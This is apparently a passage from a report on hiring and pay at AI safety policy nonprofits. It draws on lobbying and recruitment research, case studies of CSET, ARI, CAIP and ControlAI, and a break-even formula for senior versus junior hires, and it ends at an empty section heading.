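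Expertise seems to help lobbyists connect with politicians of the other party. About 26 percent of the specialist lobbyists connected to a given politician belonged to the other party, compared with 17 percent of the non-specialists. Bertrand and colleagues interpret this as a sign that politicians want information from experts who don't share their bias. The effect is limited, since most connected lobbyists were still non-specialists from the politician's own party. But a nonprofit that can't recruit a Republican may make some progress with Republican offices by sending someone who knows the subject well.

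Companies can also justify paying more because they keep the gains. A chip maker that expects a change in export rules to bring in $50 million can rationally spend a lot on someone who may influence that change. A charity that helps improve the same rules receives no extra money for doing so. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had no direct evidence that lobbying clients got value for their fees, but nonprofits must still compete with what those clients are willing to pay.

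### Three experiments on who applies

In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied a recruitment drive for government jobs in Mexico. The recruiters randomly assigned the salary announced at each site, and later made job offers at random. Applicants took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. The sample was 1,920 people from 113 schools in 106 localities, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials on poverty.

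Higher salaries attracted more able applicants, with no sign that they were less motivated. Higher offers also persuaded more people to accept. The labour supply elasticity was around 2, so a 10 percent rise in pay increased the number of people willing to take the job by about 20 percent. The figure is probably different for senior staff in Washington, but it gives a sense of scale. Of the hypothetical 1,000 people considered earlier for GovAI's head of US policy, eight met every requirement. At an elasticity of 2, raising the salary by 20 percent, from $187,500 to $225,000, would increase that to about eleven, a smaller gain than dropping one of the requirements would bring.

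The experiment in Zambia varied the career prospects advertised to applicants rather than pay. In 2010 the government was creating a new community health worker post, with two workers for each of 167 rural communities. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned one of two recruitment posters to each of 48 districts. One poster emphasised the chance to rise to nurse or clinical officer, and the other emphasised serving the community. Neither mentioned a salary. Everyone hired then learned the same things about promotion during a year of training, so any later difference in their work should reflect who the posters had attracted.

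The career poster drew applicants with better exam results and more ambition. On average they were slightly less "prosocial", meaning motivated to help others, though this difference could have been due to chance. But the people hired in the career districts had higher exam scores than other recruits (27.2 against 25.6) and the same average score for prosociality. Over 18 months they made 29 percent more household visits. In their districts, 30 percent more women gave birth at a health centre.

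The paper's best-known result, a 25 percent fall in the share of underweight children, is less well supported than the findings on visits. It comes from measurements of 582 children, and a difference that large would arise by chance 6 to 11 percent of the time, depending on the statistical test.

Deserranno (2019) studied recruitment in Uganda for a job at a nongovernmental organisation, combining health promotion with commercial work. As Ashraf and colleagues summarise the study, the expectation of higher earnings discouraged prosocial people from applying. Health promoters who earned less than they had expected were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years.

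### Why the results differ

The experiments' headline results differ, but in both Zambia and Uganda, better rewards seem to have made the applicant pool less prosocial. The Zambian programme avoided hiring less prosocial staff because its panels picked from the top of the pool, where applicants in both groups of districts were equally committed. If the panels had chosen at random, the career districts would have ended up with less prosocial staff.

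Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Able people have good alternatives, so an able person who applies for a modestly paid public job probably cares about the work. Someone with few alternatives may apply just for the salary. Raising the rewards attracts more of both, and an employer who can recognise ability will mostly hire able people who care about the work. The hiring panels in Zambia could probably also judge commitment directly, because three of the five members were from the local neighbourhood health committee.

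The Ugandan result depends on how applicants interpreted the pay. The position was new, so people had to guess what it involved, and Deserranno argues that they took higher pay as a sign that the job did less for the community. They could easily draw that conclusion because the job combined selling with health work. In Zambia, the job title and description made the social purpose clear whichever poster people saw.

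Senior policy jobs at AI safety nonprofits fall somewhere in between. People already in the field know what GovAI does, so a higher salary won't change their view of its purpose. A Commerce Department official who has never heard of GovAI might take a salary of $205,000 as a sign of a serious think tank, and one of $320,000 as a sign of a trade association or a company front, or just as easily of secure funding. An advertisement that says who pays for the work and what it is for should leave less room for guessing.

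The Zambian data provide some evidence against a separate worry, that pay weakens the commitment of people who have already joined. Recruits who had seen the community poster learned about promotion only during training. Before and after they learned of it, the researchers asked them to show their priorities by dividing 50 beans among the job's benefits. The second time, they put 27 percent more beans on career prospects and 15 percent fewer on serving the community. Yet only 4 percent of them dropped out during that year, and afterwards they were no more likely to leave than the other recruits.

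The Zambian study also suggests offering career prospects, not just money. A government official who joins a six-person policy team may see no route to promotion. Such routes can exist, as when IAPS promoted Jenny Marron from policy director to executive director, and a nonprofit could describe them in its job advertisement. The routes need to be real, but not everyone has to take them. By 2019, only five of the 307 Zambian health workers had applied for the training that leads to higher posts.

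### Pay given up for a mission

Economists call the pay that someone gives up for a job's other merits a compensating differential. If a person turns down $250,000 from a company and takes $200,000 from a charity because the work matters more to them, the differential is $50,000. The merits can include independence, interesting colleagues or shorter hours as well as the mission. The term also covers extra pay that makes up for danger or night shifts.

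The hypothetical candidates below differ both in how much they would give up and in what else they could earn.

| Candidate | Best other salary | Most they would give up | Lowest nonprofit salary they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $320,000 at an AI company | $130,000 | $190,000 |
| Defence official | $320,000 at an AI company | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Agency executive | $228,000 in current government job | $8,000 | $220,000 |

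At $205,000, a nonprofit can hire only the lawyer. At $225,000 it can also hire the agency executive, who would give up almost nothing for the mission. At $240,000 it can also hire the defence official, who would give up ten times as much as the executive. A small raise can therefore lower the pool's average commitment, while a larger one can add a strongly committed person.

Applying at current salaries shows commitment in the lawyer's case, but not when the nonprofit's salary would be a raise, as it would for many congressional staff. Some employers argued in interviews that anyone who applies at these salaries has already shown commitment, but to use pay as a test of commitment, employers have to know what the candidate is turning down.

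Research on whether nonprofit staff accept lower pay is mixed. Weisbrod (1983) found that lawyers at public interest firms earned much less than comparable lawyers in private practice. Leete (2001), using the 1990 US census, found no general pay gap between nonprofit and for-profit workers in similar occupations and industries, although some industries did have gaps. Weisbrod's lawyers are much closer to senior policy staff than the average nonprofit worker is, who is more likely to be a nurse or a teacher. But comparing lawyers overstates how much pay they gave up if those who chose public interest work would have earned less than other lawyers in private practice too.

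The gap between GovAI and Anthropic has the same problem. The midpoints of their pay ranges are $132,500 apart, but no one knows how many people have been willing to give that up. Anyone who joined GovAI without a company offer gave up less, and anyone who turned down a large grant of shares gave up more.

### How far the findings carry

The two lobbying studies cover Washington and many of the kinds of people a nonprofit might hire, but they measure prices for lobbyists at outside firms, who bill clients by contract. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues left out in-house lobbyists because no record ties revenue to them individually, and a nonprofit's policy director is an in-house employee. The studies also measure what firms charged, not what lobbyists earned. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2005 Washington Post report of starting salaries around $300,000 for the best-connected aides, or roughly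 half a million in 2026 dollars, which suggests that a good part of the fees reached them.

The results may apply even less to people from agencies. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues expected former agency staff to depend more on expertise and less on contacts than the congressional staff they studied. If so, an export control specialist from the Commerce Department should keep more of their value after a change of administration than a legislative director would after their senator lost an election. Both datasets end in 2008, before the rise of the AI companies, but knowing an Appropriations chairman probably still has some value.

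The pay experiments are less comparable to hiring senior policy staff. The Zambian job paid $290 a month, and about half of the people qualified for it had no paid work, whereas senior officials have plenty of alternatives. Ashraf and colleagues expect their result to be stronger where the private sector is well developed, because able people there have more alternatives to turn down.

These findings also depend on conditions that policy nonprofits only partly meet. The job's social value must be common knowledge, but many officials doubt that AI risk is serious. The people hiring must be able to recognise ability, but several AI safety employers admit that they struggle to judge experience from outside the field. Stricter formal requirements are no substitute for that judgement, since the measured traits that best predicted performance explained only 44 percent of the gap in household visits.

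The number of applicants may matter most. Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people for each position. A nonprofit with one plausible finalist can't choose the most committed candidate, and will learn that person's motives only after hiring them. A visitor programme like the one GovAI has considered would let the nonprofit learn them sooner. With four or five finalists, the risk that a higher salary weakens commitment looks small, and would be easier to accept if the nonprofit asked each finalist what other offers they had and why they might turn them down.

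## Four organisations and their staffing choices

Nobody has run an experiment on how AI policy groups should staff themselves, so directors and donors argue from the histories of particular organisations. Four of these made very different staffing choices. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put former intelligence and defence officials in charge of a large research staff. A former congressman leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Center for AI Policy hired experienced Washington lobbyists on a small budget, and ControlAI recruits committed people whether or not they know the AI safety field.

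### CSET

CSET is a Georgetown University think tank on emerging technology and security. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, launched it in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* both list this sum. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021, bringing its three published grants to $101.92 million. CSET reported the last increase as $42 million rather than $38.92 million, but its total of over $100 million for 2019 to 2025 is consistent with the published grants.

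The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation, IARPA. Open Philanthropy thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and had enough government experience to be taken seriously on them, a combination it considered unique. It checked his reputation in private conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking. Four of the seven founding colleagues it named had also held government posts, including William Hannas, a former senior China analyst at the CIA, and Dewey Murdick, a former deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy.

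CSET probably paid some of its best-known people less than a full salary. Jamie Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, was a distinguished fellow while running an institute at Syracuse University. Ben Buchanan was a faculty fellow who also taught at Georgetown. A small charity outside a university would find such arrangements harder to copy.

By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff. Open Philanthropy's funding, spread evenly over the seven years from 2019 to 2025, comes to about $14.6 million a year, or roughly $290,000 for each of 50 people. This is only a rough guide because CSET had other donors, its headcount changed, and the funding presumably also paid for data and university overheads.

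CSET reported in 2021 that it had produced more than 120 reports, and that the White House, a Senate committee and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had cited its research. Anyone can check these citations, although Matheny was a member of that commission. Former CSET staff had gone to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Buchanan, who later became the White House's special adviser on AI, had published a book on cybersecurity before he joined CSET, so he might have reached the White House without it. But the centre gave people who knew about AI somewhere to work until a government wanted them.

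Open Philanthropy, the funder, had the most detailed reservations. In 2019 it worried that it was too early to give officials useful advice on advanced AI, and that drawing attention to the subject might lead to premature regulation. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny left for the White House in 2021 and later became head of RAND. Murdick took over, and Open Philanthropy made the $38.92 million grant that August. That decision was probably easier because the founding team included a second former official who was ready to lead.

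Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended CSET in a report on protecting the long-term future, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. But people who want more lobbying would object to CSET's model, since it produces nonpartisan analysis and doesn't campaign for bills.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) runs a charity and a 501(c)(4). Both have received large grants from Open Philanthropy, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, which quotes a list of advocacy groups by a former employee of the Center for AI Policy. The former employee considers ARI probably the safest choice for a donor, but less in need of money than other groups.

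ARI's president, Brad Carson, represented Oklahoma in the House as a Democrat and later held senior posts at the Pentagon. The former officials on his staff and his outside advisers give the organisation contacts in Congress, the Commerce Department and the defence world. The same former employee thought ARI had built the biggest team working on AI policy advocacy. Its tax returns for 2026 won't appear until 2027, so outsiders can't yet work out what the current team costs per head.

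Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the competing Center for AI Policy, wrote in 2025 that ARI and IAPS were better placed than his own group to advance moderate bills, such as those to increase funding for NIST, the federal standards institute, or create a national pool of computing power for academics. He meant this partly as a reason to fund his own group, which wanted binding rules on AI developers. ARI's approach makes sense for an organisation staffed by former officials, who know which bills can attract votes. But experience in Congress doesn't settle whether those bills would do much to prevent a catastrophe.

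In late 2025, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, also launched Public First, a separate group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Few AI researchers could have started a group led by a former member of Congress from each party. But in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's advocacy arm, which gives critics a reason to question whether ARI's leader is independent of a company whose regulation ARI works on.

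### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced AI systems. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Much of that team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined as legislative director, ended up running the organisation while still writing its model bill and grant applications.

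Within about a year, CAIP's main problem changed from a shortage of people to a shortage of money. According to Green-Lowe, several donors wrote six-figure cheques in 2024 after half an hour on Zoom. CAIP spent about 80 hours finding and recruiting each new member of staff, and about one hour raising that person's pay for a year. In 2025 its income fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 in reserves, a little over a month's spending, and Green-Lowe was encouraging staff to look for other jobs. CAIP closed soon afterwards.

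CAIP's government relations team had three members, including a former legislative director to a Republican congressman and a former senior technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley. Green-Lowe says all three had at least ten years on Capitol Hill, though the careers he describes include time at trade associations and a drone delivery company. The communications director had more than 30 years' experience and had advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign. The policy team was much younger than these staff.

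Green-Lowe wanted the people from AI safety to learn lobbying and the lobbyists to learn about AI risk. He thought the mix worked well in the end, but he warned that nobody could learn either skill overnight.

CAIP's minimum budget was $1.6 million a year for ten people, or $160,000 per person including office space and events. Pay and health insurance took about 93 percent of that, or roughly $149,000 per person. The range IAPS advertised for its policy director starts at $141,000 in salary alone. Green-Lowe says his staff had accepted pay well below their market rate because they believed in the work. When he offered even less in 2024, the applicants "tended to have serious and obvious problems". This is one manager's impression, but it is consistent with the Mexican pay experiment.

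An organisation that hires one well-connected lobbyist may soon need several other people as well. Only two of the ten people in the budget were lobbyists, and they covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe argued that they couldn't do the job without policy and technical experts, organisers and a communications director. When CAIP had tried to do without some of these roles, congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its bill, and it lost credibility because it had no good answer.

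CAIP reported 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 mentions in mainstream media in just under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff. Green-Lowe says three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but he wouldn't name them because that would breach Washington norms, so outsiders can't check the edits. None of the three bills became law, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. Three offices also named CAIP in press releases about bills it supported, and it says it was the only group publicly listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have paid for checks on buyers of synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe later said CAIP cost its donors about $2 million. That is almost $5,000 per meeting if the other work is ignored, but cost per meeting is a poor measure of value, since half an hour with a committee's lawyer can matter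 far more than ten meetings with junior staff.

Critics faulted both CAIP's hiring and its results. A former member of its policy team wrote that several people he had consulted thought its biggest mistake was probably hiring too fast. That put people in jobs that didn't suit them and left gaps in technical expertise. He also wrote that disagreements over direction led two founding members to leave early. One, a co-founder well known in AI safety, left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after CAIP began. Green-Lowe came to believe donors had given the co-founder's departure far too much weight.

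In May 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that none of the funders had shared any specific criticism of CAIP's work, but the Open Philanthropy rejection he later published contains some. The funder praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes". It judged CAIP's lobbying record better than expected, though not strong enough. It also explained that money for 501(c)(4) groups was scarce because of their tax treatment and the sensitivities involved. CAIP's lobbyists had long records in Washington, so either their experience produced less than Green-Lowe believed, or the funder couldn't see what it had produced.

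### Do grantmakers know enough about lobbying?

In a series of posts collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argued that US AI governance employed about three researchers for every advocate, and that advocates should outnumber researchers. He blamed grantmakers, who he thought preferred research because most of them had been researchers.

To show this, he reviewed the public biographies of staff at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. He defined an expert as someone with several years' work in politics or government that included trying to persuade others of a political position. One person clearly qualified. He gave half credit for each of five borderline cases and 15 percent for each of ten people with a little political experience, for a total of five experts. Using a similar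 method, he counted 19 researchers, almost four for every expert.

The weights are arbitrary, and the borderline group includes jobs that Longview hadn't yet filled. But his basic finding doesn't depend on the weights. Even if all five borderline cases counted as full experts, the 15 people with mainly research backgrounds would outnumber the experts by more than two to one. He couldn't count some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders because they are anonymous, but one of them told CAIP that they weren't a "DC insider" and had mainly deferred to people who were.

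Funders do consult such people, but Green-Lowe says many of the advisers were quite junior, for example congressional fellows who had just moved to Washington. He also credits Open Philanthropy with hiring a political expert in April 2025, shortly after it rejected CAIP. His own organisation had just failed for lack of grants, so he had an obvious reason to find fault with the funders who turned it down.

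For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, published a year later in May 2026, Weronika Zurek asked a grantmaker working on AI governance about the complaint that people in such jobs have little experience of advocacy. The grantmaker answered that a senior person already doing valuable work on AI safety usually gives up too much by moving to grantmaking. The grantmaker also made the two arguments described earlier, about the risk of hiring experienced outsiders and the weak feedback in policy work. This is one person's view, and Zurek didn't present it as an answer to Green-Lowe in particular.

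The opportunity-cost argument is persuasive for the few people already in the field, but it applies much less to the former officials whom Green-Lowe wanted funders to recruit. In June 2025 he described Washington as full of Democrats out of power, moderate Republicans and civil servants who had lost their jobs. Hiring one of them to make grants wouldn't take anybody away from AI safety, but that person might not share the funder's aims, a risk the grantmaker considered too high.

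If the results of advocacy are too slow and unclear for advocates to learn from, they are also too unclear for a funder to judge a lobbying record from outside, as Open Philanthropy did with CAIP. Green-Lowe agrees that feedback is poor. He concludes that funders should publish criteria and score every application against them, as the government homelessness programmes he used to work with do. One grantmaker objected that advocates would then chase the score, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe answered that funders could score the quality of meetings too. Somebody would have to judge that quality, though, and a person who has attended a few hundred lobbying meetings would probably do it better than someone who has not.

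Another grantmaker warned Green-Lowe that public complaints like his would make it harder to recruit grantmakers with political experience. Green-Lowe accepted that this might be true but expected the benefits to outweigh it.

### ControlAI

ControlAI campaigns in Britain and the United States for a ban on superintelligence. Its *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026), posted in May, offers between $90,000 and $160,000 and says that most people will start no higher than the midpoint, $125,000. That is two-thirds of the midpoint GovAI advertised for its head of US policy. The advertisement doesn't give ControlAI's budget or team size, so the salary, which excludes benefits and other costs, is the only indication of its spending per employee.

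ControlAI will consider both early-career and experienced people for the same job, and may hire several. The May advertisement lists military service, intelligence work or national security policy experience as a strong advantage, and emphasises Republican members of Congress more than the group's other version of the posting does. So the group wants government experience, but isn't willing to wait for it or accept less committed candidates to get it.

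ControlAI's confidence that committed people can quickly learn what they need seems to conflict with Green-Lowe's experience, but the two groups were teaching different skills. CAIP wanted staff who could discuss the details of a licensing and audit regime with committee lawyers. ControlAI needs people who can explain one danger clearly, ask a legislator to take a public position and keep going after dozens of refusals. A capable 26-year-old might learn to do that within a few months without being ready to negotiate the wording of a defence bill.

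ControlAI says it has briefed more than 160 British parliamentarians and the prime minister's office, and that more than 110 lawmakers support its campaign. Outsiders could check much of the second claim, because the group asks lawmakers to take a public stance, but the briefings are private and harder to check. The advertisement also mentions coverage in *The Guardian* and *TIME*, but press coverage doesn't by itself verify the numbers. The two Houses of Parliament together have more than 1,400 members, so 110 supporters is under 8 percent of them, which is respectable for a small campaign.

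These results may not carry over to Washington. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that when CAIP raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, the staff tended to respond with blank stares and end the meeting quickly. Opinion may have changed since then, but ControlAI's American campaign is too new to show whether it has. Some people who share ControlAI's concerns have also criticised it. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected to an earlier campaign that called AI companies' voluntary safety policies counterproductive. The commenter thought ControlAI should have called them insufficient, because companies that expected an attack might not adopt such policies at all.

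### Comparing the four

| Organisation | Legal form | Who does the policy work | Known money | Yearly cost per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Part of a university | Former senior officials and a large research staff | $101.9 million from Open Philanthropy, 2019–2025 | About $290,000 |
| ARI | Charity and 501(c)(4) | Former congressman, former officials, in-house researchers | Large Open Philanthropy grants to both arms | No 2026 tax returns until 2027 |
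| CAIP | 501(c)(4) | Experienced lobbyists and younger policy staff | About $2 million in all | $160,000 |
| ControlAI | 501(c)(4) | Committed people at any career stage | Not stated | Salary of $90,000–160,000, plus other costs |

CSET received about fifty times as much money as CAIP, so it is impossible to tell how much of CSET's success came from hiring former officials. The groups also report different kinds of results. CSET counts reports and citations, CAIP counted meetings and edits to bills, and ControlAI counts lawmakers. The organisations reported all of these figures themselves, while seeking money or staff or announcing a grant. The choice of cases also matters, since CAIP is well known largely because its director wrote at length about its closure, and a group that hired only junior staff and closed without publicity would be much harder to find.

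CSET and CAIP both lost their founders, but their funding changed in opposite directions. Open Philanthropy had said that Matheny's departure would make it reconsider its support for CSET, yet it gave the centre more money after he left. CAIP lost most of its donors' money, although they had given no such warning. Matheny's successor had a strong record in government, but CSET also had a university behind it, dozens of staff and years of guaranteed funding. CAIP had none of these, so the comparison can't isolate the value of a senior successor.

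None of the four histories shows what the organisation would have achieved with different staff. CAIP comes closest, because it began with inexperienced volunteers and then brought in professionals, but Green-Lowe gives its results only for the whole period. ControlAI could make a better comparison if it hires both early-career and senior advisers for the same job and records how many meetings each secures and how many lawmakers later take a public position. It would have to assign congressional offices at random, because otherwise the senior advisers would probably get the difficult ones.

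## Comparing one senior hire with several junior ones

A director planning next year's budget can't wait for ControlAI or anyone else to run that trial. The director can still calculate how much more useful a senior hire would have to be than a junior one to justify the extra cost, though this won't measure how good a particular candidate is.

### The break-even formula

Let S be the fully loaded yearly cost of a senior hire and J that of a junior hire. One senior hire then costs as much as S/J juniors. If S is $350,000 and J is $125,000, that is 2.8 juniors. The $350,000 consists of a salary of about $250,000 plus 40 percent for other costs. That salary is above GovAI's posted range for its head of US policy and close to what Coefficient Giving pays a programme officer in Washington.

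The horizon, T, is the number of years for which the work will matter. A director might choose a short horizon because they expect the most important decisions about AI to come soon, or because the organisation's funding will run out. The ramp-up time, r, is the number of years before a hire becomes productive. The retention rate, p, is the share of juniors who stay rather than leave for law school, a ministry or a company.

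Over the horizon, the juniors together provide (S/J) × p × (T − r_junior) productive years. The senior person provides T − r_senior. The senior hire is therefore the better buy if one productive senior year is worth more junior years than this:

(S/J) × p × (T − r_junior) / (T − r_senior)

Suppose that 70 percent of juniors stay, that a junior needs 18 months to become productive and that a senior person needs six. Of the 2.8 juniors, 1.96 stay. Over three years, each of those gives 1.5 productive years and the senior person gives 2.5, so the threshold is 1.96 × 1.5 / 2.5, or about 1.2. Over ten years it is 1.96 × 8.5 / 9.5, or about 1.75. On these assumptions it never rises above 1.96. If the horizon is 18 months or less, the juniors produce nothing in time and any useful senior person is the better hire.

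These thresholds are low, since few people would say that a good former legislative director is worth only 1.2 new graduates. If the assumptions are roughly right and the formula leaves nothing out, nonprofits should hire the senior person nearly every time.

### Which assumptions matter

The 70 percent is a guess. MATS reports that 80 percent of the people who took its programme before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek doubts that the rate across all advanced fellowships is much higher, and gives several reasons why it might be lower. Staying with one employer, which the formula counts, is also harder than staying in the field. The table changes one assumption at a time.

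| Assumption changed | Threshold over 3 years | Threshold over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 1.75 |
| Senior hire costs $250,000 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| Senior hire costs $450,000 | 1.51 | 2.25 |
| Junior costs $100,000 | 1.47 | 2.19 |
| Junior costs $150,000 | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| 50 percent of juniors stay | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| 90 percent of juniors stay | 1.51 | 2.25 |
| Juniors productive after 6 months | 1.96 | 1.96 |
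| Juniors productive after 2 years | 0.78 | 1.65 |
| Senior hire productive at once | 0.98 | 1.67 |
| Senior hire productive after 1 year | 1.47 | 1.85 |

The threshold changes in proportion to the cost ratio and to the share of juniors who stay, whatever the horizon. Over three years, it ranges from 0.78 to 1.96 depending on how fast juniors learn, but over ten years their learning speed hardly affects it. The case for hiring seniors under short timelines therefore depends heavily on juniors learning slowly. Asya Bergal's view that newcomers often do useful work in under a year would weaken that case if it held for policy.

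The formula also assumes that the senior person stays for the whole period. Jason Matheny left CSET after about two years, and IAPS promoted its policy director out of the job within about the same time. If a senior hire is as likely to leave as a junior, the 0.7 applies to both sides and cancels out, so the threshold becomes 1.7 over three years and 2.5 over ten. Losing its only senior person would also cost a nonprofit all of that person's work, whereas it would still have the other juniors if one left.

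Junior turnover probably costs the nonprofit less than the formula implies, because the nonprofit stops paying people who leave and can hire replacements. Over ten years, a bigger distortion is that the formula treats a junior as no better and no more expensive in year nine than in year two. Someone with eight years' experience may be close to senior, but will want a salary to match.

### Searches, raises and supervision

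Finding a senior person can take many months. During a six-month search, the nonprofit loses half a year of work but saves half a year's salary. If it would otherwise spend the same total on juniors, the search raises the three-year threshold only from 1.18 to 1.23, and a year-long search raises it to 1.31. An executive search firm commonly charges about a third of the first year's pay, or some $83,000 on a $250,000 salary, which alone would raise the threshold to about 1.27. The formula doesn't include managers' time or the chance that a search ends with nobody hired and the grant about to expire.

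Raises for colleagues can cost much more. Suppose a nonprofit pays its new head of policy $110,000 above its scale, four colleagues with similar responsibilities object, and the board gives each of them another $60,000. The hire now costs $350,000 a year more than the scale allowed. If S in the formula already includes the new person's own premium, the four raises add $240,000 and bring S to $590,000. The threshold rises to about 2.0 over three years and 3.0 over ten, higher than any single change in the table would take it.

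That money isn't all wasted. The four colleagues may be underpaid too, and the formula ignores the value of a raise that keeps a good research director from leaving for a company. But a nonprofit that expects to give the raises should include them in the grant application, because agreeing to fund one high salary doesn't commit a donor to funding five.

Supervision costs favour the senior hire. If each junior takes half a day a week from a manager who costs $350,000 a year, that adds $35,000 to the junior's annual cost, so J becomes $160,000 and the three-year threshold falls to 0.92. This assumes the nonprofit can buy more of the manager's time, which it often can't.

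Organisations in the effective altruism (EA) movement ran into this limit years ago. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, 80,000 Hours (2018), a charity that advises people in the movement on their careers, tried to explain why groups that valued their staff so highly still hired slowly. It pointed to a fixed number of management slots and to "trust bottlenecks", meaning that new staff can't do high-stakes work alone until someone has trained and watched them for a long time. A commenter on the post argued that senior people add little to this load because they either manage others or already know what they are doing, and that even someone who did nothing but train juniors couldn't manage dozens at once.

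Briefing a committee is high-stakes work, so a junior's value depends on who else is on the team. Suppose a policy team has one experienced manager, who can supervise four juniors. If the team has two juniors, the money for a senior hire would buy 2.8 more, and most of them would get proper guidance. If it already has four, the new juniors would get very little. If that halved their output, the three-year threshold would fall to 0.6, and a senior hire who could supervise would also make the existing juniors more useful. A team with three former officials and no research assistants would probably do better to hire juniors. Because senior and junior staff are complements as well as alternatives, the same formula can give different answers for two nonprofits with identical budgets.

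### What employers said a hire was worth

The formula doesn't specify how much a year of senior work is worth. The closest estimates come from a series of surveys that asked leaders of effective altruism organisations to put a monetary value on their staff. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and its successor, *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), each had fewer than 40 respondents, most of whom responded at a leaders' forum in Oakland.

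The main question was how much money the organisation would need today to be indifferent to a typical recent hire being unavailable, to it or to anyone else, for three years. The median answer for a senior hire was $1 million in 2017 and $3 million in 2018. For a junior hire, it was $250,000 in 2017 and $450,000 in 2018. In 2018, the answers for senior hires ranged from $380,000 at the 10th percentile to $20 million at the 90th, and nine of the 27 people who answered named at least $10 million.

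The senior staff in question were mostly people like directors of operations and research, not policy staff. But 80,000 Hours also asked what Open Philanthropy should pay to immediately add certain kinds of people to the community, including someone who could win a senior US government security post dealing with AI. The published table has an unlabeled row whose position matches this job. That row's median is $2.5 million, the same as for a technical AI safety researcher, and its mean is $11.8 million. Only 18 people answered.

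In both years, leaders named government and policy experts more often than any other need for the movement as a whole, with 23 mentions, but only six or seven named them as a need of their own organisation. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether the respondents wanted these experts to work in government, in outside organisations or in new policy groups.

The figures soon drew criticism, much of which 80,000 Hours accepted. Respondents were valuing people who had already worked out well, after their organisations had found and trained them. A new hire might fail, and finding one takes time that managers could spend making grants or meeting officials. The question was also about forgoing additional donations, not spending the existing budget. A group with no good use for more money would give up a lot of hypothetical donations without valuing the employee highly. Many respondents answered quickly,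 and some may have read the previous year's results first.

The person who wrote the question later said in the comments that its framing was probably a mistake. Another commenter objected to the phrase "talent constrained" because these organisations turned away good applicants and seemed to lack the capacity to use them. By May 2019, 80,000 Hours no longer considered the precise numbers a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers.

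Later surveys asked more careful questions. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* covered 25 people at another leaders' meeting in 2024 and appears to be the most recent of its kind. On average, respondents valued filling a junior role rather than leaving it empty at $272,222, and filling a senior one at $1.45 million. These means are well above the typical answer because a few respondents named very large sums. Some respondents said the questions were too hard, and they had only 30 minutes for the whole survey. The organisers had chosen attendees with the movement's branding and funding in mind, so presumably few of them were hiring lobbyists.

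The ratio between senior and junior values may be more reliable than the amounts themselves, since a respondent who inflates one figure will probably inflate the other. On each question, the median senior hire was worth four to five times the median junior one. In the worked example a senior hire costs 2.8 times as much, so these employers would get more value for money from senior hires. Rethink Priorities also suggested that many of the movement's organisations probably pay senior staff less than four to five times what they pay juniors. But including the raises for colleagues would increase the cost ratio to 4.7, and the advantage would more or less disappear.

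The 2024 survey also distinguished the value of a hire from the extra value of the first choice over the second, which matters when a nonprofit is deciding how much more to pay its first choice. For senior roles the difference averaged $455,278. Paying the first choice an extra $110,000 a year would exceed that in about four years. If the four colleagues also got their raises, the added pay would exceed it in less than 16 months, and the nonprofit might be better off hiring its second choice at the normal salary. For junior roles the difference was only $88,737, and the median value of the second choice was about $95,000, which Rethink Priorities considered close to the cost of making the hire.

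Most leaders of organisations are senior themselves, which gives them reasons to value seniors highly. The lobbying research offers a rough outside check. Former congressional staff brought in about twice as much revenue as lobbyists without government experience. Those two groups aren't the same as senior and junior policy staff, but a ratio of two exceeds the basic threshold at both horizons. It doesn't exceed the ten-year threshold if four colleagues get raises or if senior staff leave as often as juniors.

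In the 2018 survey, respondents also said how long they would wait to get two people of the same ability in place of their last good hire. The median was two years, which implies that they discounted later hires by 41 percent a year and later donations by only 16 percent. 80,000 Hours had serious doubts about this question, and some respondents misread it. If a nonprofit discounted its work by 41 percent a year, the ten-year threshold would fall from 1.75 to about 1.4, because juniors do most of their work later.

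### What junior programmes cost

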